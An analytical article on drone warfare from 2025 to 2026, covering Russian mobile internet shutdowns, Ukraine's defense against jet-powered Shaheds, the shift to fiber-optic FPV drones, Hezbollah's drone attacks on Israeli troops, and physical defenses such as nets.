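A drone with a SIM card can use mobile networks to navigate or stay in touch with its operator, and Russian authorities say they cut mobile internet to prevent this. The monitoring project Na Svyazi counted ten shutdowns from January to April 2025, 69 in May, 662 in June and 2,099 in July, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia breaks world record for imposed online blackouts in July* (2025). By December 29 the total since May was 11,903, according to Kohanets's *Russia Recorded Nearly 12,000 Internet Shutdowns Since May 2025, Report Says*. In September 2026 monitors reported restrictions in 59 regions.

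The evidence that mobile internet shutdowns stop drones is weak. Bob Tollast, a land warfare expert at RUSI, pointed out in RUSI's *Russians feel strain of Putin's war with mobile internet shutdowns* (2026) that many Ukrainian drones have several ways to navigate. He called the shutdowns "quite a desperate tactic" because Russia was accepting growing economic losses and disruption to civilian life. The Russian lawyer Sarkis Darbinyan told Antoniuk that the shutdowns reduce attacks somewhat, but that attacks have increased anyway. Ukraine may have launched more drones for other reasons, so the increase does not prove that shutdowns are useless.

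Some shutdowns probably had little to do with drones, since Na Svyazi found them in regions that had never declared a drone threat. OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026) describes the March 2026 restrictions as part of a wider effort to cut Russians off from independent information, which included disrupting Telegram, a messaging app with more than 95 million users in Russia.

The economic costs of mobile internet shutdowns are clearer. Mobile internet carries 50 to 70 percent of Russia's data traffic, and a shutdown can cost regional economies up to 750 million rubles (€8.2 million) an hour, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Going dark* (2025). That amount would buy about 140 of Ukraine's Lima jamming systems. During a week of shutdowns in Moscow, a technical university suggested that people whose phone maps had failed could navigate by the sun and stars, according to The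 Moscow Times' *In Moscow a week of mobile internet shutdowns* (2026).

Shutdowns also block air-raid warnings. Before the Izhevsk strike, no siren sounded, and people could not receive alerts on Telegram. Na Svyazi said the restrictions had not knocked the drones off course and that a timely warning could have saved the victims. Antoniuk reports that Novaya Gazeta Europe estimated that strikes without sirens killed at least 36 civilians in Russia and occupied Crimea in summer 2026. Authorities had often chosen not to sound the sirens, which left residents more dependent on their phones.

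### Flights, ships and neighboring countries

Jamming and spoofing affect every satellite receiver in range. When New York Times reporters went to see Lima's antennas near Kyiv in November 2026, their guide's navigation system showed the car in Peru. According to RNTF, Ukraine interferes with satellite navigation only some of the time, partly because civilians depend on it.

Ships use the same signals, so a jammer that protects a port can also mislead the vessels entering it. Crews can use radar and landmarks instead, but ships broadcast their satellite positions to one another, so other ships may still see them in the wrong place. Airliners have inertial systems and ground beacons as backups. The attacks themselves disrupt air passengers in Russia more obviously than the jamming does. UNN reported that drones and balloons over the Moscow region delayed more than 370 flights on October 9,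 2026.

Drones that lose their way can also cross borders. In May 2026 Lithuania accused Russia of steering Ukrainian drones into NATO countries (Livingstone, 2026, *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*). Intent is hard to establish because a drone that Russia deliberately steers into Lithuania may follow much the same path as one that drifts there after Russia jams it.

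## Jet-powered Shaheds, June to December 2026

In May 2026 Ukraine was stopping more than 90 percent of Russia's long-range drones, increasingly with interceptor drones that could catch propeller-driven Shaheds but few faster targets. Russia responded by building thousands of Shaheds with jet engines. It launched 2,730 of them in September, and Ukraine stopped only about 55 percent, according to figures from President Zelensky cited in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). On December 6 Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander in chief, said Ukraine was stopping at least 80 percent of them.

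### From 350 a month to about 4,000

Ukrainian military intelligence sees the jet-powered Geran-4 as Russia's response to interceptor drones. Russia had finished preparing to mass-produce it by January 2026 and began using it against Ukraine in May, according to *Ukraine's defence intelligence details Russia's new Geran-4 jet-powered strike drone* (Defence Industry Europe). A Sting interceptor made the first confirmed kill of a Geran-4 on May 3 (Khomenko, 2026, *Ukraine Shoots Down Russia's New Geran-4 Jet Drone in First Documented Intercept*).

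At first Russia often sent its jet-powered Shaheds against cities near the front. The drones burn so much fuel at top speed that they can fly fast for most of the way only if the target is within a few hundred kilometers, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026).

*A war of drones* says Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds* (Culverwell, 2026) reports that Beskrestnov had counted 2,500 in August with a day or two of the month left. He wrote that the drones were going straight from the factory to launch. That fits a mid-August military intelligence estimate, reported in The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*, that about 3,000 were being built per month.

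Ukraine did not publish the number of jet-powered Shaheds launched in October, but its other figures imply one. *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026) gives the General Staff's interception rate for jets as 66 percent. *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) lists 2,688 jets destroyed. Dividing 2,688 by 66 percent gives about 4,070 launches. The General Staff's combined totals for jet and propeller Shaheds imply about 3,900 jet launches, which matches within rounding.

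In late August Russia also began launching drones steadily through the day, especially at Kyiv, instead of massing them at night. Air raid alerts then lasted so long that the government looked for ways to keep shops and public transportation open during them. Railways, gas stations, shopping centers and grain exports were among the targets, according to the Associated Press report *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (ABC News, 2026).

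### What speed did to guns and interceptors

The new jet drones can reach 600 km/h, more than three times the speed of a propeller-driven Shahed. bne IntelliNews' *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors* reports that this leaves the cheap defenses only a few seconds to react. The jets also fly higher, which helps explain the short reaction time, because speed alone would not reduce it that much.

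A low Shahed that flies directly over a heavy machine gun with a range of 1,800 meters stays within range for 72 seconds at 180 km/h and 22 seconds at 600 km/h. If the faster drone passes overhead at a height of 1,700 meters, it crosses only the top of the area the gun can reach, and the crew has about 7 seconds to find it, aim and fire.

Volodymyr Serdiuk, who commands a machine-gun crew east of Kyiv, compared chasing jet-powered drones to "chasing a pig in the forest." Associated Press reporters watched his crew run outside when one appeared on their tablet, but it sped past out of reach. This happened repeatedly that night.

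Interceptor drones had a different problem. The fastest ones in wide use typically reached 300 to 400 km/h, so they could not catch a jet from behind. A slower interceptor can still hit a faster drone from ahead, provided that

sin θ ≤ v / u

where v is the interceptor's speed, u is the drone's, and θ is the angle between the drone's course and the direction from the drone to the interceptor. At 350 km/h against 550 km/h, θ can be at most about 40 degrees. Crews to the side of that cone or behind the drone have no chance, however much battery they have, and a turn by the drone can put a crew outside it. A head-on approach, at up to 900 km/h, also gives the pilot only about half as long to line up as against a propeller-driven Shahed.

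An interceptor should be at least 25 percent faster than its target to chase it reliably, according to The Defence Blog's *Ukraine's drone hunters can't keep up with Russia's fastest drones*. That means 750 km/h against a jet-powered drone flying at 600 km/h. Even at that speed, by the chase formula given earlier, the interceptor has to fly five times the initial gap to catch the drone. Crews still shot down some jet-powered drones with older interceptors in the spring and early summer. A Ukrainian quoted by The Defence Blog attributed this to luck, skill and the drones slowing down when they maneuver.

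### Whether Ukraine prepared too late

Ukraine's political and military leaders anticipated the jets, although *A war of drones* argues that they did not and that this failure left Russia a step ahead. Syrskyi, then still commander in chief, warned on June 4 that Russia planned to raise the jets' share of its strike drones to half and that Ukraine needed "a timely response." Beskrestnov, who was advising the defense minister, had predicted the change after Ukraine stopped 95 percent of the drones in one raid.

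The stronger criticism is that Ukraine acted too slowly. By August 29, Russia had launched more than 4,000 jet-powered Shaheds in three months. That day the new defense minister, Yevhen Khmara, said Ukraine had field-tested four possible interceptors and needed to produce thousands. Russia had been ready for mass production since January. It is unclear when Ukrainian intelligence learned this, so some of the criticism may be hindsight.

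Ukraine also had good reasons to keep buying slower interceptors in the spring, since they were working and Russia was still launching thousands of propeller-driven drones a month. But their success gave Russia more reason to use a faster Shahed. A manager at Grim Tech, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that Russia was attacking Kyiv almost entirely with jet drones because the older interceptors had stopped about 90 percent of slow ones (Adamowski, 2026, *Ukrainian industry scrambles to field interceptors against Russian jet drones*).

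### Fighters, missiles and turrets

Existing fighter jets could catch the drones. Drapatyi said in December that F-16s were shooting down about 40 percent of jet-powered Shaheds. Fenbert presents this as a share of all the jet-powered Shaheds, while Glavcom's report of the same briefing can also be read as a share of those destroyed. In the week of November 22 to 28, F-16s would have shot down about 450 on the first reading or 350 on the second, which is at least 50 a day. Ukraine also uses French-made Mirages, but Khmara gave no separate figure for them.

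According to Glavcom, Drapatyi said the F-16 pilots were using missiles, not cannon. He did not say which type, and the cost depends heavily on it. If each of 350 kills took one guided rocket at $20,000, the week's ammunition would cost $7 million. At $450,000 per missile, the lowest price Pettyjohn and Campbell give for a short-range air defense missile, it would cost about $158 million. Misses would add to both figures.

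Drapatyi acknowledged problems with the supply of air-to-air missiles for F-16s and for Ukraine's Soviet-designed MiGs. Many of the F-16s were also out of service awaiting repairs at the start of October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses*. Zelensky told allies on November 18 that maintenance was still limiting the F-16s' flying time, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *How Ukraine Is Adapting Its Air Defenses to Russia's Jet-Powered Drones* (2026).

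Ukraine had hundreds of large-caliber gun turrets in service by mid-October, including some around Kyiv. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Can Hit 600 KM/H* reports that Khmara considered them effective against jet-powered Shaheds, but he gave no number of kills. An automated turret should aim faster than a person can, though the drone still crosses the turret's range in seconds. Ukraine also fires surface-to-air missiles at the jet-powered drones, but it has to import the effective ones. Kyiv has two rings of jammers for Shaheds with different kinds of control.

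### New interceptors

Several Ukrainian companies were developing faster interceptors by late summer. TechRadar's *A Ukrainian aircraft is now hunting Russian kamikaze drones with jet power* described the Alexa Spatium, a small turbojet aircraft that flies home if it misses. This could save a lot of money. For example, if a hypothetical $20,000 interceptor succeeds half the time, a kill costs $40,000 on average if every flight uses one up, but $20,000 plus fuel and repairs if the ones that miss return.

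| Interceptor | Speed | State when last reported |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa Spatium | Jet-powered; no figure | In use by late August |
| Bullet, faster version (General Cherry) | About 450 km/h planned | In September, release planned for the fall |
| Grim Tech's jet interceptor | 500–700 km/h planned | In September, due for presentation by the end of October |
| BlueBird Tech's jet interceptor | No figure | Early development in September |
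| Bars | No figure | Used in combat by mid-October |
| New Wild Hornets model | No figure | First stage of combat tests complete by December 4 |

By the 25 percent rule, the new Bullet could chase drones flying at up to 360 km/h, and Grim Tech's fastest version could chase drones flying at up to 560 km/h. Neither could reliably catch a jet-powered Shahed from behind at 600 km/h, though both could reach one from a wider range of angles than the older interceptors could.

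The Bars has the best published combat result. Khmara said one unit launched five and destroyed five targets. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an interceptor that works 70 percent of the time would destroy five out of five targets about one time in six, and officials are more likely to mention successes.

Kyrylo Budanov, who heads the president's office, said around the end of September that new interceptors were already hitting jet Shaheds in combat but were difficult to mass-produce. He expected them to be ready for the hardest part of the winter, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). Manufacturers told the Associated Press that building enough interceptors and training pilots could take up to six months, or until about the end of March 2027. On November 23 Zelensky was still announcing plans to buy more Ukrainian-made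 systems. New interceptors therefore probably account for only a small part of the improvement so far.

### Reconciling the interception rates

The published rates for jet-powered Shaheds range from 55 to 84 percent, mainly because they cover different periods. All come from Ukrainian officials or from counts of their reports.

| Period in 2026 | What the rate covers | Stopped | Rate | Original source |
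|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | All jets | about 1,500 of 2,730 | about 55% | Zelensky |
| Late September | Jets in large raids | no figure | 57% | Zelensky, September 28 |
| September 30, daytime | Jets in 12 hours | 146 of 174 | 84% | Air Force |
| Reported October 27 | Geran-4 only | no figure | nearly 60% | General Staff |
| October | All jets | 2,688 of about 4,070 | 66% | General Staff and Defense Ministry |
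| November | Jets in night raids | 2,062 of 2,809 | 73% | Air Force daily reports |
| November 22–28 | All jets | 871 of 1,126 | 77.4% | General Staff |
| November 28–December 4 | All jets | over 900 of roughly 1,170 | about 77% | General Staff |
| Early December | All jets | no figure | at least 80% | Drapatyi, December 6 |

The 84 percent on September 30 includes jets that the defenders jammed. It was a record for one daytime attack, so it is a poor guide to the average. Even in early December, results varied a lot from night to night. Ukrinform reported that Ukraine stopped 44 of 71 drones of all types on the night of December 3–4 (*Air defense neutralized 44 of 71 drones*, 2026) and 117 of 127 two nights later (*Air defense neutralized 117 of 127 drones*, 2026).

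The interception rate of nearly 60 percent in *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says* (Murdoch, 2026) covers only the Geran-4. The General Staff reported 66 percent for all jet drones in October. The Geran-4 may be harder to stop than other models, or its rate may include earlier weeks.

NV reported that when Zelensky gave the 57 percent rate, he also said Ukraine was stopping 70 percent of "standard drones" in large raids. This is surprisingly low, since two days later the defenders stopped 108 of the 111 drones without jet engines. The 70 percent may have been the rate for all drones together. If jet-powered drones made up 60 percent of a raid, and Ukraine stopped 57 percent of them and 90 percent of the rest, the combined rate would be about 70 percent.

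The November count, which excludes daytime attacks, comes from Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026), an anonymous newsletter that adds up the Air Force's reports. The two weekly counts include daytime attacks and come from General Staff posts quoted in the Center for Journalistic Investigations' *Air defense neutralized 83% of Russian drones this week* (2026) and Ukrinform's *Defense forces neutralized over 900 jet-powered Shaheds in a week* (2026). For the second week, the General Staff said only that jets made up more than two-thirds of over 1,750 drones, so the 77 percent is approximate. Drapatyi's "at least 80" is a little higher, but the difference could be due to a slight underestimate of the number stopped.

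In the week of November 22 to 28, Ukraine stopped 91 percent of the drones without jet engines, about the same as its rate for all drones in May. Jets therefore accounted for almost all of the fall in its overall rate to 83 percent. They made up 59 percent of launches but about 78 percent of the drones that got through (255 of roughly 325), according to Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*.

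### A recovery in the rate, but not in the number getting through

Russia began using many more jet-powered Shaheds in July. Ukraine's interception rate rose from 55 percent in September to 66 percent in October, so the first clear improvement took three to four months. Reaching the high 70s took almost five months. Without monthly rates for July and August, it is impossible to tell when the defense was at its worst.

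Russia kept launching more jets while Ukraine improved, which canceled most of the benefit.

| Period | Jets launched per day | Jets not stopped per day |
|---|---|---|
| September | 91 | 41 |
| October | about 131 | about 45 |
| November 22–28 | 161 | 36 |

Between September and late November, the share of jets getting through fell by half, but the number getting through fell by only about an eighth. About 46 drones of all types got through each day in that November week, more than twice the May average of 20. Drapatyi called the remaining 20 percent of jets a "bloody awful situation." The United Nations found that civilian deaths in October were 95 percent higher than a year earlier, although missiles caused some of that increase.

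Since August, Ukraine has also tried to destroy the drones before launch by striking factories and launch sites. Drapatyi named Tsymliansk in Russia, and Donetsk and Hvardiiske in occupied Ukraine, among the main sites. He admitted that these strikes had achieved little so far, according to Glavcom.

Russia is already building faster drones, and Ukraine is working on ways to stop them, according to *Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour* (Mukhina, October 2026). An interceptor would have to fly at about 1,000 km/h to chase one reliably.

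## Front-line jamming and the move to fiber-optic drones

Russia got many of its long-range drones past Ukraine's interceptors by using jet engines. At the front, it got its small FPV drones past Ukraine's jammers by steering them through a fiber-optic cable instead of by radio. Russian troops began using these fiber-optic drones in spring 2024, and Ukraine soon copied them. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that by September 2026 fiber-optic models made up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth.

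### How a jammer breaks the radio links

An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio links. The control link carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and the video link carries the camera's picture back. If either fails, the pilot can no longer steer the drone onto a target.

To break the control link, a jammer has to drown out the pilot's signal where the drone receives it. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so

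jamming / signal = (Pⱼ / Pₚ) × (dₚ / dⱼ)²

where Pⱼ and Pₚ are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and dⱼ and dₚ are their distances from the drone. If both have the same power, and the pilot is 10 kilometers from the drone while the jammer is 1 kilometer away, the jamming is 100 times stronger than the signal. At 100 meters it is 10,000 times stronger. A small jammer on a truck may therefore have no effect for most of the flight and still cut control near the end. For example, suppose the drone can tolerate jamming 100 times stronger than the pilot's signal. A jammer with a tenth of the transmitter's power would cut the link about 300 meters out, when a drone flying at 100 km/h is 11 seconds from the truck.

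The video link runs from the drone to the pilot, so the jammer has to drown out the drone's signal at the pilot's receiver. When the drone is near its target, it is about as far from the pilot as the jammer is, so the jammer needs more power than the drone's small transmitter. Hills and buildings may block a jammer on the ground while the drone still has a clear path to the pilot, but the drone loses this advantage as it descends.

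Pilots often lose the link to a drone when it flies near the ground, even without jamming. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes how pilots make the drone climb, point it at the target and hope it stays on course after they lose control, which makes it hard to hit something as small as a doorway.

### How many FPV flights failed

Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025 and kept statistics on its flights. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the other figures.

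| Result | Share of flights |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Russian jamming brought the drone down | 31% |
| Hit the target, but the warhead did not explode | about 10% |
| Ukrainian jamming brought the drone down | about 3% |
| Interference from another drone | at least 3% |
| Other causes, such as pilot error and dead batteries | up to about 10% |

Jamming by both sides thus caused about 60 percent of the failures. If the jammed flights had succeeded as often as the rest, the team would have hit its target about 65 percent of the time instead of 43. The table leaves out missions the team turned down because of weather, faults or jamming. With those included, the success rate was 20 to 30 percent.

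These numbers come from one team in a part of the front with some of the heaviest fighting, but another unit reported something similar. In May 2025 the commander of the Azov brigade's drone battalion, call sign Yas, said the share of radio-controlled drones that reached their targets could drop to 30 percent. He blamed crowded frequencies as well as jamming, according to TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s Fiber-Optic Drone War*.

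Jamming also hinders the side that uses it. Jajcay's team could not fly its drones, sometimes for hours, while Ukrainian jammers were on. Infantry with portable jammers often switched them on as soon as they heard a drone, without finding out whose it was.

### From new frequencies to a cable

FPV drones used cheap analog radios on a handful of frequencies. According to Yas, Russian forces learned to jam the control channel and quickly distributed the solution to their troops. Azov's pilots changed frequencies, and Russia learned to jam the new ones too. The video link went through the same cycle. Yas did not date the steps, but they had all happened by May 2025.

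Changing frequencies still helps the pilot, because a jammer that covers more of them has to spread its power. A jammer covering a band ten times as wide has a tenth of the power on each frequency, and by the formula above its range falls to about a third. Its crew can compensate with more power or more jammers, and Russia had plenty of jammers.

Pilots also began sending a second drone to relay the signal. A relay 1 kilometer from the attack drone delivers a signal 100 times stronger than an equally powerful transmitter 10 kilometers away. Before attacking inside a building, Azov's crews sometimes landed a relay on its roof, which Yas said gave them a perfect picture. But the radio-controlled drones that the Ukrainian government supplied still usually couldn't operate more than 5 to 8 kilometers beyond the front line.

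Radio jamming did not work on drones controlled through fiber-optic cable. Onboard image recognition can also get around jamming by steering a drone over the last stretch without a pilot. The table shows how fiber-optic drones spread. Its shares cover different forces and areas, so they do not form a single series.

| Date | Development | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | First Russian use | TWZ |
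| August 2024 | Russia begins using them at scale, in its Kursk region | Sutea |
| May 2025 | Less than 5% of the drones in Azov's drone battalion | TWZ |
| January 2026 | At most 15% of all drones along the front | Ukrainska Pravda |
| May 2026 | 90% of Russian attack drones in one part of Kharkiv region | Gwara Media |
| September 2026 | 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard | Vivdych |

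The January estimate comes from a Ukrainian military analyst in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), and the May 2026 figure comes from a Ukrainian drone operator quoted by Gwara Media (2026). *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) describes the first large-scale use.

Ukraine's armed forces received 374,000 fiber-optic drones through the Defense Procurement Agency in 2025 and more than 92 percent of that number again by April 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). Average monthly deliveries rose from about 31,000 to at least 86,000. The Russian maker of one popular model, the Knyaz Vandal, claimed in January to build up to 50,000 a month.

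### What the cable gives and what it costs

The cable carries both commands and video, so there is no radio signal for the enemy to jam or trace. The picture stays clear until impact, even when the drone flies behind a hill or into a building. Without a transmitter draining the battery, a drone can also land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) reports that Russia was using such "sleeper" drones on Ukrainian supply roads in early 2026.

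Early buyers did not always get these benefits. Some manufacturers resold Chinese cable systems without understanding them and left the radio on, so Azov's soldiers had to switch it off themselves.

The spool weighs more than a kilogram, and the drone might carry a warhead of one to three kilograms. The extra weight slows the drone and reduces the explosives or batteries it can carry. A longer cable makes this worse. The cable can also snag on trees or power lines. Jajcay writes that pilots cannot really circle a target or double back without risking a tangle, and that several refused to use fiber-optic drones unless they had to.

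Yas put the success rate of a working fiber-optic drone at about 50 percent. That is below the 65 percent that Jajcay's figures suggest for radio drones without jamming, so the cable appears to cause a fair number of failures. Long cables were especially unreliable at first. According to a social media post reproduced by TWZ, the Ukrainian manufacturer Alexey Babenko said in spring 2025 that Ukrainian drones succeeded only 30 percent of the time at 15 kilometers, compared with 80 percent for Russian ones at up to 20 kilometers.

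Fiber-optic drones were also more expensive. In 2025 one with a range of 10 kilometers cost about $1,200, while a flight by a radio-controlled drone cost about $500. If half of the fiber-optic drones succeed, each hit costs $2,400, and radio-controlled drones are cheaper per hit if they succeed more than about 21 percent of the time. Jajcay's team averaged twice that rate, but he writes that attacks became "effectively impossible" wherever Russian jammers were on. The cable was therefore worth buying for heavily jammed places or valuable targets well before it was worth buying for general use.

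The supply of fiber-optic cable limits both armies. China has more than 60 percent of the world's capacity for making optical fiber, according to a July 2026 report by Taiwan's Central News Agency. Russia orders pre-wound spools from China. Ukrainian companies mostly wind their own on homemade machines. One kink can ruin a spool, and a brief power cut can ruin a whole batch. A drone commander from Ukraine's territorial defense said his crew had made three or four trips under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.

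The range of fiber-optic drones has grown anyway. Most Ukrainian units were flying them 15 to 25 kilometers in January 2026. In the Kharkiv region, Russian cables lengthened from 20 or 30 kilometers in 2025 to 50 in 2026. According to ISW, Russia has also fitted fiber-optic drones with relays that let other drones operate up to 60 kilometers away. In November 2026 Beskrestnov reported that Russia was making more use of a fiber-optic version of the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone. This version flies at a height of only 50 meters (NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026)).

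### The supply roads in Kursk

Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and held part of it for seven months. Its troops there depended on one main supply route, from the Ukrainian city of Sumy to the Russian town of Sudzha. The route was an ideal target for fiber-optic drones, because Russian pilots knew where the trucks had to pass and the trucks' jammers had no effect.

An elite Russian drone unit called Rubicon joined the battle in Kursk months into Ukraine's invasion and methodically attacked Ukrainian supply lines, according to RFE/RL. A Ukrainian medic quoted by Sutea said that "our logistics just collapsed" because fiber-optic drones were watching every route. Sutea reports that Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, a ratio he calls unprecedented. He also found that a disproportionate share of Russian fiber-optic strike videos between August 2024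 and September 2025 came from Kursk. But the vehicle losses include those caused by other weapons, and the bloggers who published the videos chose which strikes to show.

Russia was also attacking on the ground with much larger forces. The BBC, as summarized by The Jerusalem Post, reported that Russia had sent tens of thousands of troops to contain the invasion and push the Ukrainians back. According to a Forbes report summarized by Euromaidan Press, fresh North Korean troops, Russian marines and paratroopers attacked alongside Rubicon in the final offensive and threatened to surround an estimated 10,000 Ukrainians. A Ukrainian mortar commander told the think tank CEPA that Russia was constantly dropping guided bombs as well as sending FPV drones.

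In the last days, these attacks worked together. On March 9, 2025, Russia dropped a three-ton glide bomb on a bridge that Ukraine used for supplies. Three days later, fiber-optic drones flown from 20 kilometers away overwhelmed the area around the road, according to NZ Herald. By then Russian troops were within 5 kilometers of the highway (The Moscow Times, 2025). Ukrainian soldiers retreated at night and left vehicles and equipment behind.

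From 5 kilometers away, Russia could also hit the road with artillery and many radio-controlled drones. The cable therefore mattered most earlier, when the road was still out of range of most other drones. It still mattered afterward because Ukraine could not jam it. Fiber-optic drones probably cut off the position's supplies sooner than artillery and bombs would have. But it was the ground advance that threatened to trap the troops, and Ukraine might have held on longer with a second good road.

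Russia then used the same method farther south. In late July 2025, according to ISW, Ukrainian soldiers said drones were hitting two or three vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, forcing troops to carry supplies on foot. Ukraine was still defending the area, whereas similar attacks on a supply road in Kursk had led to a quick withdrawal.

### Stopping a drone that cannot be jammed

Microphones, cameras and some radars can detect fiber-optic drones, but usually only when the drone is close. DW therefore overstated the problem when it reported in 2026 that neither Russia nor Ukraine had found a way to detect them. The drones fly just 20 to 50 meters above the ground, according to UNITED24 Media.

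Soldiers on both sides carry shotguns, which Sutea calls a last resort. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 28 meters a second. If a shotgun is effective to about 50 meters, the soldier has less than two seconds to hit the drone.

Another drone can ram the attacker or cut its cable. A May 2025 report reproduced by TWZ describes a Russian FPV drone finding a Ukrainian fiber-optic drone and cutting the cable with its rotors. Drones crossing the cable can also cut it by accident, so most systems had a radio backup by August 2025, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). A fiber-optic drone should be fairly easy for a small interceptor to catch because it is heavy and cannot turn freely. However, the public evidence is mostly individual videos, so it is hard to say how often ramming or cable cutting works.

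Physical barriers such as nets over roads and steel mesh on vehicles do not depend on early warning, and both armies have built a lot of them.

Killing a drone pilot or forcing him to move back can stop many drones at once. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) reports that Russia systematically searches for Ukrainian drone pilots, radars and command posts, then attacks them with artillery, glide bombs and its own fiber-optic drones. Russia also sends groups of two to five soldiers to slip between Ukrainian positions. Ukrainian drones have to search for these soldiers close to their own lines, which helps Russia locate the pilots.

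The farther a pilot is from the front, the less cable is left to reach past it. A pilot 5 kilometers behind the front with a 20-kilometer cable can reach 15 kilometers past it. If Russian strikes push the pilot back to 15 kilometers, that falls to 5. Longer cables make up for this loss. A fiber-optic drone also gives the enemy no radio signal to trace to the pilot, so the enemy has to look for the crew's vehicles, antennas and movements instead. Watling considers the Russian campaign increasingly effective at inflicting casualties, but thinks Russia wastes many of the opportunities it creates.

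### Hezbollah's drones in 2026

Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese armed group, used fiber-optic drones against Israeli forces in 2026. Israel's military released pictures of FPV drones its troops had captured in southern Lebanon, and AP (2026) published an April 13 photograph of a fiber-optic drone and its cable in a backyard in the Israeli town of Kiryat Shmona. Hezbollah had claimed more than 70 attacks with explosive drones since March, according to *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* (Crissy, 2026). Not all of those attacks used fiber-optic drones, but fiber-optic drones became the group's main weapon against Israeli troops in Lebanon after a ceasefire in mid-April.

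Hezbollah's drones killed at least 12 Israeli soldiers between March and June, a third of Israel's military deaths in Lebanon then, according to Diamond's *Israel’s military and tech industry race to counter Hezbollah’s latest threat*. ISW's *Hezbollah’s Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (2026) attributes most Israeli deaths there to FPV drones, but it counts only deaths from the April ceasefire to mid-June, when there was less fighting of other kinds.

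Israel had about two years to prepare after these drones appeared in Ukraine. *Fatal Hezbollah attack exposes gaps in IDF preparedness for first-person view drones* (Fabian, 2026) reports that Israel began looking for solutions only during the 2026 war. A senior official told Israel Hayom (2026) that the threat was known but Israel had put too little effort into countering it. Ukrainian officials say they warned Israel and offered help.

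The army started with simple measures. By May it had supplied troops with 158,000 square meters of netting, enough to cover a square 400 meters on a side, and was buying 188,000 more (JNS's *IDF faces critical timeline to field solutions against Hezbollah’s fiber-optic drones* (2026)). It also issued shotguns and rifle rounds that break into fragments. Israeli companies offered interceptor drones and computerized rifle sights, according to Breaking Defense's *Israeli military, defense firms race to find solution to FPV drone threats* (2026).

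Warning time remained the main problem. Shai Kurianski, whose company sells drone-tracking software, told Diamond that soldiers usually heard a drone only three or four seconds before it arrived. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 100 meters in that time. He said 20 or 30 seconds of warning would make the results completely different, which is plausible, although he has a commercial interest in saying so.

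Many Israeli units began moving at night, and Hezbollah responded with thermal cameras. Israel also expanded the zone it occupies in southern Lebanon, which some officials described as a response to the drones. A wider zone can put Israeli towns out of range, but it does not protect the soldiers inside it. In June Israeli officials put the drones' range at about 19 kilometers (12 miles), but others feared Hezbollah had obtained models that could fly 60 kilometers, according to DroneXL (2026).

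Israel's Defense Ministry reported progress that month and said it had deployed some new systems (The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Ministry reports progress against Hezbollah drones*). Hezbollah's attacks became less frequent, largely because of a new ceasefire on June 26. By August Israel had tested more than 100 countermeasures, but in mid-August an explosive drone still got through and seriously wounded an Israeli officer and two soldiers. Israel responded by killing two Hezbollah commanders, one of whom it accused of involvement in drone launches.

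ISW cites a report that Hezbollah has at least 90 drone operators in southern Lebanon, working in small, scattered cells. ISW thinks the number of operators may be limiting the scale of Hezbollah's attacks for now, but does not consider this a lasting limit because Hezbollah can train a new operator in about two months. Killing operators would therefore give Israel only a short break unless it kept finding them faster than Hezbollah could replace them. The operators usually send one drone to find a target, wait for a commander's approval and then launch another, a process too slow to hit most moving vehicles. The attacks did not force Israel to withdraw.

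## Nets, cages, shelters and dispersal

A drone that gets past every jammer, gun and interceptor can still fail if a net or a concrete wall stands between it and its target. The losses from a raid are roughly

losses = L × r × k × n

where L is the number of leakers, r is the chance that a leaker reaches its target, k is the chance that the warhead then destroys it, and n is the number of vehicles, aircraft or transformers lost to each such hit. Nets reduce r by stopping or entangling the drone short of its target. Cages and shelters reduce k, because a cage sets off the warhead at a distance and a shelter absorbs blast and fragments. Dispersal reduces n by keeping things so far apart that one explosion destroys only one of them. These measures work as well against fiber-optic drones as against radio-controlled ones.

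### Nets over roads

Ukrainian military engineers hang nets on poles above and beside supply roads near the front, so trucks drive through a long tunnel of mesh. An FPV drone that flies into the mesh may snag its propellers, bounce off, or explode a few meters from the truck instead of against it.

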